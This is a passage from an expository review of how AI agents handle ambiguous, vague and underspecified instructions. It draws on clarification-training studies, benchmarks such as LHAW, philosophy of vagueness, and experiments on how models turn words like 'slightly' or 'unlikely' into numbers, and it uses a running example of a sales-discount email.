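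Covering every reading also works poorly when there are many. *ASQA* (2022) took questions from AmbigQA and asked for one paragraph that covers every reading. The questions had up to 46 readings, and the researchers dropped those with more than six because they doubted that a coherent paragraph could hold them all.

People seem to make a similar judgement. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 125 participants to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" The menu was short or long, and the customer's taste was either fairly clear or unknown. When the customer's taste was unknown, participants were more likely to list everything if the menu was short and to ask what the customer wanted if it was long.

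Giving an answer for each reading works well for requests for information, because the user can ignore the answer she didn't want. It rarely works for actions. For example, an agent that carried out both readings of the discount instruction would write to all 210 accounts, just as it would if it followed only the wide reading.

### Training a model to ask

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train a model to ask good questions at the right time, whereas the methods described so far make their calculations while the user waits. Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. At each turn, the model can think, ask a question or answer. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the user's intended meaning.

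Each attempt earns a score for the accuracy of its final answer and two further rewards. The first, counterfactual information gain, measures how much a question helped. A frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted:

*Gain = log P(correct answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer, given the conversation without it)*

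If the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 30% without the reply and 90% with it, the gain is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The gain is zero if the reply makes no difference and negative if it makes the correct answer less likely. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3 before adding it to the score.

In one test case, a user asked, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been prompted to ask when necessary replied, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and answered correctly after the user specified 2019. The missing year was strictly a gap in information, but the table narrowed it to a choice between two candidates.

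Information gain can't teach a model when to ask, because an attempt without a question receives no gain. The second reward therefore adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtracts 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous query without asking or asks about a clear one. It adds nothing if the model answers a clear query without asking. This reward requires training data that labels each query as ambiguous or clear.

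Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial documents from the PACIFIC dataset. The table gives results for versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, and its maximum is 1.

| Method | Accuracy | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
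| Prompt to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to decide whether to ask | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the when-to-ask reward | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

When the prompt let the model decide whether to ask, it asked about clear queries more often than about ambiguous ones. The last two rows show that the rewards have different effects. Without the when-to-ask reward, the model rarely asked. Without the information-gain reward, it still asked often, but its accuracy after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.700. Overall accuracy fell to 0.607 when the model in training scored its own questions instead of having a frozen copy score them.

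The 26% in the last column is a bigger problem than it looks, because only about 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions were about queries that were already clear. The rate of unnecessary questions may depend on the underlying model. With the same method, Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous queries and only 3% of clear ones. Its accuracy was 0.774, compared with 0.726 reported for a rival method, SGP, on the same model under a somewhat different test procedure.

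The results also depend on reliable answers. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the simulated user, accuracy fell to 0.677 and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. The small model's reply matched the user's intended meaning in only one of eight cases checked. When replies are this unreliable, good questions don't help during training, so the model learns to ask fewer of them. Li and colleagues note that they have not tested the method with real people, and each main result comes from a single training run.

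A few months earlier, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar idea to agents that use tools. Their clarifier is a separate small model that monitors an agent handling simulated retail and airline customers. After each tool call, it asks the customer a question or stays silent. Its reward is the change in the probability of the customer's true goal after the question and reply are added to the conversation. Most gaps in these tasks are missing details rather than competing readings, but the reward works the same way for both.

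The clarifier needs no labels for when to ask, because staying silent earns zero and an unnecessary question tends to score below zero by adding distracting text. It also differs from CIGAsk in that the model being trained scores the questions. Deng and colleagues report that the reward rose steadily, whereas Li and colleagues found that self-scoring hurt their model. The two studies differ in their tasks and in what they score, so we can't tell from them whether the scorer generally needs to be frozen.

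Across five agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task but added a net 0.3 steps, since a good question can save the agent some failed attempts. An untrained model nearly five times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks. There were only 50 of these, so a single task changes an agent's success rate on them by two percentage points. In another experiment, success rose as the researchers allowed more questions, then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to redundant conversation distracting the agent.

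Neither method uses the costs in the decision rule. Information gain is the same whether a mistake costs £3,400 or nothing, and CIGAsk's penalty for not asking is always 0.3. A model trained either way may learn which question separates the readings, but the agent still needs the costs to decide whether to ask it.

### Do questions burden people too much?

People resolve most ambiguity without noticing it, and an assistant that raised every possible reading would be exhausting. On this view, a system should pick the obvious reading, as a competent listener does.

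Under the decision rule, a system should not ask even a brief question if one reading is almost certain and a mistake would not be very serious, because the expected loss from acting on that reading is close to zero. It should ask only when the probability is spread over several readings or when missing an unlikely one would have serious consequences. Competent listeners ask in those cases too. A pharmacist who is nearly sure what a prescription says will still phone the doctor if the other reading would be dangerous.

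Tsvilodub and colleagues found some evidence of this in a second experiment, with 120 participants. Each read about a request, such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask a question or just act. Adding a second option, such as another cabinet, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on average across the scenarios, but adding a third made no further difference. When a mistake would do more harm, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating rose by about 4 points, a much smaller effect than that of uncertainty. The scenarios spelled out the possible actions, so the experiment did not test whether people would have noticed the ambiguity themselves.

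The objection does show that the burden of a question needs to be assessed as carefully as the harm from a mistake. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews research that has found that the effect of an interruption depends on its timing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, point out that one person may now supervise several agents and have to divide her attention among their questions. Their mathematical model has separate penalties for interrupting her, for the time she takes to answer, and for each period a task remains unfinished. They prove that no policy that considers each agent's task separately can always be best, because the value of answering one question depends on which others are waiting.

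Their examples concern missing facts, but the costs apply to any question. Asking about the discount could cost £50 instead of £10 if six other agents are waiting for the manager, and under the rule the agent should then write to the 40 accounts without asking. Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the reply may arrive while it is busy. In their model, the agent can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. The discount agent could post its question about the other 170 customers before it starts writing to the 40, and withdraw it if last year's mailing list shows what the manager meant.

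## How should a system apply a term with borderline cases?

Suppose the sales manager replies that only accounts with large orders should get the discount. That resolves the ambiguity, but the agent still has to decide which orders are large, and it has no list of meanings to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that a speaker who has used an ambiguous word can say which sense she meant and stay within ordinary usage. She can't settle a borderline case of a vague word that way, because an exact cutoff is not among the word's existing meanings. For example, someone who says that by "child" she meant anyone under eighteen is giving the word a special sense for a particular purpose.

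The same goes for "large", unless the manager already had a cutoff and left it out, which Peirce's test checks for. If she had none and the agent asks for the minimum order, she may say £5,000 because it is a round number or because the agent suggested it. In that case, her answer creates a new standard. The answer is still useful because she is entitled to set one, but the agent shouldn't assume that she had it in mind all along or that last year's offer followed it.

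### The sorites paradox

The trouble with drawing a line goes back to a puzzle usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. It is called the sorites paradox, from the Greek for "heap", because the original version was about how many grains of wheat make one. Applied to orders, it goes like this:

1. A £10,000 order is large.
2. If an order is large, an order £1 smaller is also large.
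3. Therefore, a £1 order is large.

The first premise is plainly true, and the second is hard to deny because £1 seems too little to matter. Yet applying the second premise 9,999 times leads to a plainly false conclusion. The argument also runs upwards, from the premise that a £1 order is not large to the conclusion that a £10,000 order isn't either. The obvious response is to reject the second premise, but in standard logic that means there is an exact amount at which an order is large although an order £1 smaller is not.

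The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) also describes a "forced march", in which a speaker has to classify each item in the series in turn. An agent deciding which orders get a discount could face the same problem. If it approves a £5,000 order and then a £4,950 order because the two are so similar, it has no reason to refuse one for £4,900, and it could continue this way until every customer gets the discount. It can avoid this by comparing every order with the same figure.

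People on a forced march, who must judge each case in a series in turn, do change their answer at some point, but that point depends on the order of the cases. The philosopher Diana Raffman predicted that if people move along a series of colours until they switch from "blue" to "green", and then go back, they will keep saying "green" for some shades they had just called blue. She and two psychologists confirmed this in an experiment. Similarly, a clerk who picks out large orders by starting from the largest may include some that she would leave out if she started from the smallest.

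### Large for whom?

Before setting a cutoff, the agent needs a comparison class, which is the group of things the speaker is judging size against. A £3,000 order may be ordinary for the company but very large for a customer who usually spends £300. If the manager wants to reward the company's biggest buyers, the class is all current orders. If she wants to encourage customers who are starting to buy more, the class is each customer's own past orders, and the agent will write to quite different people.

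*Notes to Sorites Paradox* (Hyde and Raffman, 2018) lists the comparison class as one part of the context, along with the dimension that decides whether the term applies, the categories the term contrasts with, and the speaker's purposes and interests. A warehouse manager might judge whether an order is large by pallets instead of pounds, and a company that sorts orders into small, medium and large will start "large" higher than one that has only small and large.

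People adjust vague terms to context without effort. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues note in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) that "I just brushed my teeth" fits an event some minutes ago, while "I just celebrated my birthday" still fits after a few days. They used a survey of six events, in which 100 English speakers per event rated how well "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" described it at seven distances in time. If asked to "thank everyone who recently renewed", an assistant that made the same adjustment would look back further for annual contracts than for weekly ones.

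Even once the agent has settled the comparison class, some orders will still be borderline.

### One case in numbers

Suppose that any threshold from £4,000 to £6,000 would be an acceptable way to make "large" precise for this company, and that no other threshold would. Each of these is a sharpening, a boundary that respects the term's clear cases. If the acceptable thresholds are spread evenly, the share of them that count an order between £4,000 and £6,000 as large is:

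*Share = (order − £4,000) ÷ £2,000*

A £5,500 order counts as large on 75% of the thresholds, and an order of £6,000 or more counts as large on all of them. The table divides the company's 240 accounts by order size. As before, 40 accounts have orders of £5,000 or more and 46 have orders of £4,500 or more. The other figures in the table are invented.

| Order size | Accounts | Share of thresholds on which it is large |
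|---|---|---|
| £6,000 or more | 28 | 100% |
| £5,000 to £5,999 | 12 | 50% to almost 100% |
| £4,500 to £4,999 | 6 | 25% to almost 50% |
| £4,000 to £4,499 | 4 | 0% to almost 25% |
| Under £4,000 | 190 | 0% |

An even spread of thresholds is only the simplest assumption. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives an example in which the threshold for "tall" follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm then counts as tall under half of the thresholds, and a man of 185 cm under about 84%.

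### What the main theories imply for action

Philosophers disagree about what a figure like 75% would measure. Epistemicists say that "large" has a sharp boundary, perhaps at £4,873, and that nobody can find out where it is. Timothy Williamson argues that the boundary depends on how speakers use the word, in ways too complex for anyone to work out. He adds that knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone can know that an order is large only if slightly smaller orders are large too, since otherwise she would be right by luck. For an epistemicist, 75% is the probability that the hidden boundary is no higher than £5,500, and an agent that includes the order risks being wrong. The manager can't remove that risk by consulting her intentions, because she doesn't know where the boundary is either. Even epistemicists admit that their view is hard to believe, but it preserves standard logic.

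Supervaluationists say that a claim is true if it holds on every acceptable sharpening and false if it holds on none. "The £6,000 order is large" is true, while "The £5,500 order is large" is neither true nor false, because it holds on only 75% of the acceptable thresholds. The theory also explains why some statements about borderline orders are certain. "If the £4,500 order is large, so is the £5,500 order" holds wherever the threshold is. An agent that followed this theory would act on the clear cases and leave the rest undecided, and it would never give the discount to a smaller order while refusing it to a larger one.

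An awkward consequence of the theory is that "There is an exact amount at which orders start to be large" also comes out true, since it holds on every sharpening. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require some particular amount to be the cutoff, and that no particular amount is. Critics also point out that the boundary between clear and doubtful cases is itself vague. The example uses sharp limits of £4,000 and £6,000, but it is no easier to say exactly where doubt begins than where "large" does. An agent can allow for this by treating orders slightly above £6,000 as doubtful too.

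In degree theories, a term can apply more or less, so "The £5,500 order is large" might be true to degree 0.75. This suggests that the agent should do more for larger orders, where the action allows it. A common objection is that nothing seems to justify choosing 0.75 over 0.74. Combining claims creates another problem. In a standard version, the degree of "not large" is 1 minus the degree of "large", and a claim joined by "and" gets the lower of its parts' degrees. "The £4,500 order is large and the £5,500 order is not" then has a degree of 0.25, although no single threshold could make it true. This problem affects only theories that calculate a combined claim's degree from the degrees of its parts, and Dorothy Edgington's version does not do this.

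Contextualists say that the boundary moves with the context. In Delia Graff Fara's version, the boundary is also sharp, and its location depends on what matters to the speaker at the time. Someone choosing a cherry tree for her yard will treat two trees of almost the same height as equally tall, because telling them apart isn't worth the trouble. A contextualist agent would start from the purpose of the discount. If the aim is to save on delivery, an order might count as "large" once it fills a van. But a purpose such as "reward our best accounts" also has borderline cases.

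Raffman now defends a different view, that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even within one context. She suggests that "old", applied to ballerinas, could stop applying at 33, 32 or 31.5. On this view, an agent that applies "large" from £4,800 and a colleague who applies it from £5,200 would both be using the word competently. But any stopping place is arbitrary, and it doesn't justify the agent in correcting the colleague.

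An agent doesn't need to know which theory is right to write to the 28 accounts with orders of £6,000 or more. The theories differ over what counts as a mistake with the other 22. An epistemicist would say that an agent can misclassify a £5,500 order without anyone ever finding out. On Raffman's view, it can't misclassify the order at all, though it can still choose a boundary that serves the manager badly. Of these two failures, the agent can detect and avoid only the badly chosen boundary, which is a good reason to concentrate on the purpose.

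### Drawing and using a boundary

The agent can begin with the clear cases, writing to the 28 accounts immediately and ruling out the 190 with orders under £4,000. That leaves 22 to think about. If the offer to those 22 can wait a day, the agent loses little by treating them separately.

For the remaining cases, the system can pick a boundary. Since no sharpening (a way of making the term precise) is the true one, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that we judge sharpenings by their simplicity, conservativeness and fruitfulness. A boundary of £5,000 is simpler than one of £4,873, and it is conservative because it falls among the borderline cases and doesn't reclassify the clear ones. Fruitfulness depends on the purpose. If the budget covers 46 discounts, £4,500 serves the purpose better, and if the ledger has no orders between £4,900 and £5,300, a boundary in that gap avoids treating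 near-identical customers differently.

The agent should tell the manager whatever cutoff it chooses, so that she can correct it: "I counted orders of £5,000 or more as large, which left out ten accounts between £4,000 and £4,999." If the agent presents the figure as a choice, it also doesn't have to defend £5,000 as the meaning of "large".

The system should then apply the same cutoff to every account. Judges ruling on borderline cases often reach different verdicts, and the encyclopedia discusses replacing their judgements with a lottery weighted by how close each case is to a clear one. A lottery would stop irrelevant factors from influencing the result, but two customers with identical £5,500 orders, each with a 75% chance of a discount, could get different answers. A fixed cutoff also excludes irrelevant factors, and it gives identical orders the same answer.

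Sometimes the agent can avoid a cutoff by varying the size of its response. The manager didn't specify a rate, so the discount could rise evenly from nothing at £4,000 to 10% at £6,000 and stay there. A £5,500 order would get 7.5%, or £412.50. With a flat 10% discount from £5,000, a customer whose order falls £1 short loses £500, but with the sliding scale she loses about 30p. A sliding scale doesn't work for an action that either happens or doesn't, such as closing an account, and here it commits the company to giving some discount to nearly all the borderline accounts.

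Finally, the agent can ask the manager to decide the borderline cases. The philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson distinguishes two questions about a borderline case of drunk driving. Nobody, including a judge, can reliably answer "Is this drunk driving?", but someone who knows what the legislators wanted may be well placed to answer "Should this be counted as drunk driving?" The agent should ask the second kind of question, such as "Ten accounts have orders between £4,000 and £4,999. Do you want to include them?" It should save her answer as a decision about this offer, which it can apply again without presenting it as her definition of "large".

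### Ten words for "more"

A system often has to turn a vague word into a number. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, does this with ten words for the size of an increase. From supposedly weakest to strongest, they were "slightly" and "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", "moderately", "considerably" and "substantially", "significantly", and "drastically" and "dramatically".

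The model managed an invented workforce whose time was divided among three tasks. In one condition, it read "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", or the same sentence with another of the words, and used a tool to set the new share. In the other, the prompt also gave the current share, one of ten values from 0% to 89%. Tabach ran each combination 30 times at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Another 20 control runs requested exact numbers, bringing the total to 6,620 runs. The model reproduced those numbers exactly, so any distortion came from how it handled the words.

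When the prompt didn't give the current share, the model's median answers for the ten words took only five different values at temperature 0. In every run, it answered 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly". It answered 70% for "drastically" and "dramatically". Stronger words still generally got higher numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.845 between a word's supposed strength and the model's number (1 would be a perfect match). The main exception was "moderately", which got 45%, less than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model took it to mean "keep things moderate", which would make this partly a problem of ambiguity.

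When the prompt gave the current share, that share had more effect overall than the word did, except when the share was low. The table shows how much of the variation in the model's numbers, measured by rank, each factor accounted for at temperature 0. The figures in a row come from separate tests, so they don't have to add up to 100%.

| Starting share | Explained by the word | Explained by the starting share |
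|---|---|---|
| All values | 7.9% | 78.2% |
| 0% to 25% | 65.3% | 12.5% |
| 32% to 75% | 6.5% | 88.0% |

The stronger words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones when the start was 0% or 5%. The gap was 5 points when the start was 50%, and there was no gap at 75%, where all ten words gave a median of 80%.

At 89%, the model didn't use the tool in 121 of 300 runs at temperature 0, and usually explained that the shares had to add up to 100%. The five weakest words always produced a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never produced an increase, and "dramatically" produced one in 1 of 30 runs. "Drastically" produced one in 28 of 30 runs, with a median result of 91.2%.

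Raising the temperature to 0.7 left these patterns in place but made the model less consistent. The share of word-and-start combinations that gave more than one answer rose from 24% to 69%. An agent that interprets "slightly" separately for each department could therefore treat identical departments differently, which is another reason to choose a number once and reuse it.

The experiment tested one model on one invented task, and only with requests for increases. Tabach built the scale of words himself, taking only three from the lists in a standard grammar, and hasn't yet checked it with people, who may not agree that "somewhat" is stronger than "slightly". He also didn't test a request with no intensity word, so the 50% answers could be the model's usual response to any request for "more". The prompt in that condition didn't give the current share either, so we can infer little from those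 answers about the size of the increase. The split between low and high starting shares is also tentative, because he chose it after seeing the results.

### Is dependence on the starting point an error?

Tabach says it makes sense for a system near capacity to respond differently from one with plenty of room, but he also calls the result an alignment problem, because users can't count on a word to have a fixed numerical meaning. That standard is too strict, because ordinary words don't have such meanings. "Just" covers a different length of time in "I just brushed my teeth" than in "I just had a birthday." Adding five points doubles a 5% share but only modestly increases a 75% share, so a sensible assistant would take the starting share into account.

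Words can still differ from one another when their meanings depend on context. In the model that Kenneweg and colleagues fitted to their human ratings, each expression keeps its own profile and the event only changes the time scale, so "just" and "long time ago" remain distinct for every event. By that standard, Haiku's behaviour at 75% looks like a fault. With 25 points left before 100%, it could have raised the share to 77% for "slightly" and 90% for "drastically", but it added five points in both cases.

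A share of 89% can rise by only 11 points, so declining to "significantly" increase it, and explaining why, is a reasonable way to return a doubtful case to the user. But the model nearly always acted on one of the near-synonyms "drastically" and "dramatically" and almost never on the other. Context can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. No one has yet given people the same task, so we don't know whether they would distinguish between all ten words.

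### How do models compare with people?

Other recent studies do include human judgements, but they ask models to interpret or use vague words, not to act on them. Some, such as *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), concern quantities. That paper sets out a standard analysis in which "Many customers complained" is true if the number who complained is above some large number set by the context. It reports that models that process both images and text do worse than people with such words. It notes that the models may have a poor grasp of the contextual threshold or may simply estimate the number of objects poorly.

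*VAQUUM* (2025) addresses part of that difficulty by pairing images with exact object counts. People used a slider to rate how well statements with words like "a few" and "many" fitted each image. Models partly followed the human pattern, but how closely depended on how the researchers posed the question.

Words for probability have better human data, because psychologists have asked people for decades to put numbers on them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 such expressions. They compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. Taken together, the models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models tended to give higher numbers.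 People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models come closer to treating the two words as exact opposites, which would add up to 100.

Asking models to explain their numbers made most of them more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. In another test, each model turned a number into a word and later turned that word back into a number. Most models ended reasonably close to the original number, but a few did no better than chance. An agent that passes "unlikely" to another agent instead of "15%" may therefore lose information even if both run on the same model.

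Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used earlier research to compile the levels of confidence people attach to 115 expressions. They then tested whether these values predicted when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 were right, based on the expressions the models used about their own answers. The values did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school maths problems. One reason is that models often use "possible" when they are much more confident than a person using the word would be. The researchers propose learning separate values for each model from how often it is right when it uses each expression.

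"Possible" also produced the largest gap between models and people in the study by Petridis and colleagues. The models averaged about 51% and people about 37%, but the human average is misleading because people split into two groups, one answering near zero and the other near 50%. The two groups seem to reflect two readings, "not ruled out" and "about as likely as not", rather than one vague meaning. If a manager tells an agent to "hold any payment where fraud is possible", reading the word as 37% might suit neither kind of speaker, so the agent should ask which she means.

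## How should a system fill in what the user never said?

Suppose the sales manager has confirmed that the discount goes to the 40 customers and partners with orders of £5,000 or more. Her instruction is no longer ambiguous or vague, but the agent still can't send the offer because she hasn't given a discount rate, and studying her words more closely won't reveal it. What the agent should do depends on why she left the rate out.

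### Four reasons for leaving something out

If the manager doesn't care whether the emails go out at ten or eleven, the agent should pick a time without asking her.

She may have a preference that she forgot to mention or thought the agent knew. Perhaps she wants 10%, the same as last year. In that case there is a right answer, and the agent should infer it from the records or ask her, whichever has the smaller downside under the rule for competing readings.

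The user may not have formed a preference yet. If she has never thought about how long the offer should run, she may just make up a date when the agent asks for one. The agent can help more by giving her options and explaining their consequences. An offer that ends in two weeks may bring orders into this quarter, while one that runs for two months gives customers time to get a purchase approved.

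Or she may be assuming a restriction that seemed too obvious to state. She didn't tell the agent to hide each recipient's address from the other 39, because any competent colleague would do so. The agent should respect that limit without being told.

The instruction omits the detail in all four cases, so its wording doesn't show which one applies. It can help to imagine telling the manager afterwards what the agent did. She would shrug at an email sent at eleven, correct a 5% rate, have to think about a two-month deadline, and be appalled that every customer could see the others' addresses. The harm from misjudging the case varies just as much. A needless question about the hour wastes a minute of her time, but an agent that treats her customers' privacy as a free choice may lose her the customers.

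Someone who is still forming a preference is also likely to change her mind. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into dialogues in which the user revises or withdraws requirements. Eight models produced fully correct solutions less often in these dialogues than when they received the same final task in one message. Giving them the correct final requirements narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it. An agent that offers the manager options should therefore keep a record of her current choice and drop the options she has rejected.

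### How listeners supply what speakers omit

People leave things out of almost everything they say, and listeners usually supply them correctly. The classic explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, meaning that she says enough, says what she believes, keeps to the point and speaks clearly. When her words alone seem to fall short, listeners look for something she could have meant that is consistent with that assumption. Grice called this inferred meaning an implicature. In his example, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be pointless if the garage were shut, so the driver infers that the passer-by thinks it is open.

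An implicature can narrow down the missing rate. Suppose the manager adds, "We have £15,000 left for promotions." She hasn't mentioned a limit, but the remark would be irrelevant unless she wanted the discounts to fit the budget. The 40 orders come to at least £200,000, so the rate can't be more than 7.5%. She could then add, "but don't worry about that", which would cancel the implicature without contradicting what she said.

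*Conversational Impliciture* (Kent Bach, 1994) describes omissions that Grice's account doesn't cover well, in which the speaker means a fuller version of the sentence she used. Bach called this an impliciture, with an "i", and distinguished two ways of filling out the sentence. "Steel isn't strong enough" needs completion, because it has no definite meaning until the listener knows what the steel is for. "You're not going to die", said to a child with a cut finger, is complete but absurd if taken literally, so the listener expands it to "You're not going to die from this cut". An instruction such as "Offer them a discount" needs completion with a rate before an agent can act on it. "Email everyone the new prices" needs expansion, since "everyone" means everyone on the customer list, not everyone in the address book. Many restrictions that seem too obvious to state are expansions of this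 kind.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, set out in *Relevance* (1986), focuses more on how listeners search for an interpretation. An interpretation is more relevant the more the listener learns from it and the less effort it takes. Listeners try interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stop at the first that is as relevant as they had reason to expect. Relevance theorists count much of what Bach calls impliciture as part of what the speaker communicates explicitly, but an agent has to recover the same content either way. The stopping rule matters more to an agent, because the interpretation that comes to mind first depends on what the listener already knows.

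All three accounts rely on background that the speaker and listener share. Grice made this a condition of implicature, requiring the speaker to think the listener can work out what she means. The manager leaves out the rate because a colleague who attended last week's pricing meeting would know it. If the agent has no record of the meeting, it can reason as well as the colleague and still get the rate wrong.

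Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that a model in this position falls back on what the average user would want. They call this a rational strategy, because training rewards helpful answers and often penalizes evasive ones. They also argue that a larger model will only get better at predicting the average user, which doesn't help someone who differs from the average. They propose a second model that uses lessons from earlier conversations to rewrite the user's message as a full instruction. Under the same approach, the discount agent would read last year's offers before guessing.

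### What happens when details go missing from long tasks?

*LHAW*, the benchmark from February 2026 that classes "Book a reasonable flight" as underspecified, tests how agents cope with omissions in long tasks. Pu and colleagues start from complete tasks and have a model pick out pieces of information that they could remove. These may concern the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file, or the background. The model scores each piece at 0, 0.5 or 1 for how badly the task needs it (criticality) and for how easily an agent could guess it (guessability). The pieces to remove are those with the highest priority:

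*Priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)*

Under this formula, a discount rate that the task requires has a priority of 1 if nothing hints at it, and 0 if the agent could easily find it in last year's offer.

A model's estimate of what matters could be wrong, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on the altered tasks. They call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably fill it in and succeed. Of 233 altered tasks made from one source of office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. The other 18 had become different tasks that an agent could complete as written.

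These labels depend on the agent as well as the gap. An agent that guesses a missing detail correctly one time in four will fail three attempts in a row 42% of the time, which would make a divergent gap look outcome-critical. The same gap could be benign for an agent that guesses better or has access to more files.

The final benchmark has 285 tasks, each with one or two pieces deleted. Agents attempted them with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. The user answered only questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise told the agent to use its judgement. The table shows results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

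| Model | Complete task | Details deleted | Deleted, with a user to ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Much of the drop comes from the design of the test. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that the top three models in the table could already solve, and chose the mix so that half the gaps were outcome-critical. The figures therefore don't show how often real requests fail for lack of a detail. The partial recovery is more informative, because the user had every missing answer and the agents still didn't get all of them. A model that judged the agents' questions found quality problems with most of GPT-5.2's, usually because they combined several questions into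 one.

Asking more often didn't guarantee a larger gain. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, although GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt and Sonnet in about three-quarters of them. But on software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and rose from 69% to 91%.

How a prompt describes the user also affects how many questions an agent asks. When the prompt described the user as sitting with Sonnet and waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. A single sentence about the user's availability could therefore change how many gaps an agent fills by guessing.

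Pu and colleagues also report that loose wording such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

### Which missing details are worth asking about?

A system facing many gaps in an instruction needs to identify which ones matter. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig studied this for bug reports in *Asking What Matters* (April 2026). They took 500 reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests for the solutions, and had GPT-5 rewrite each one three times, leaving out different kinds of information. On a sample of 700 rewrites, a coding agent's success rate was 23.7%, down from 43.8% with the full reports.

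To measure how much each omission hurt performance, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither the error message nor the software version, 30% with only the message, 24% with only the version, and 40% with both. The message adds 10 points if it arrives before the version and 16 if it arrives after, so its Shapley value is the average, 13 points. The version's is 7, and together they account for the whole gain of 20. With more kinds of information, the method averages each one's contribution over every possible order of arrival.

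Vijayvargiya and colleagues applied this to statistical models that predicted success from the kinds of information present. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the highest average value at 0.183. Details of how to implement the fix came next at 0.098, followed by the software version and environment. A description of what the program should have done had a value of 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so this ranking is tentative, but it differs from a ranking by how often each kind of information is missing. For example, only 3% of the underspecified reports they had studied by hand lacked version details. A system that asks about whatever users most often leave out may therefore miss the information that would help it most.

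The user also has to be able to answer the question. The researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about the shortened reports, and counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do. "Share the stack trace" (the record of where a program crashed) worked better than "What is the middleware execution order?", and "Which Python version?" worked better than "What is the optimal version?" Asking for a ten-line example also worked better than asking for a description of the whole system. The full report is an imperfect stand-in for the user, who may know things she never wrote down.

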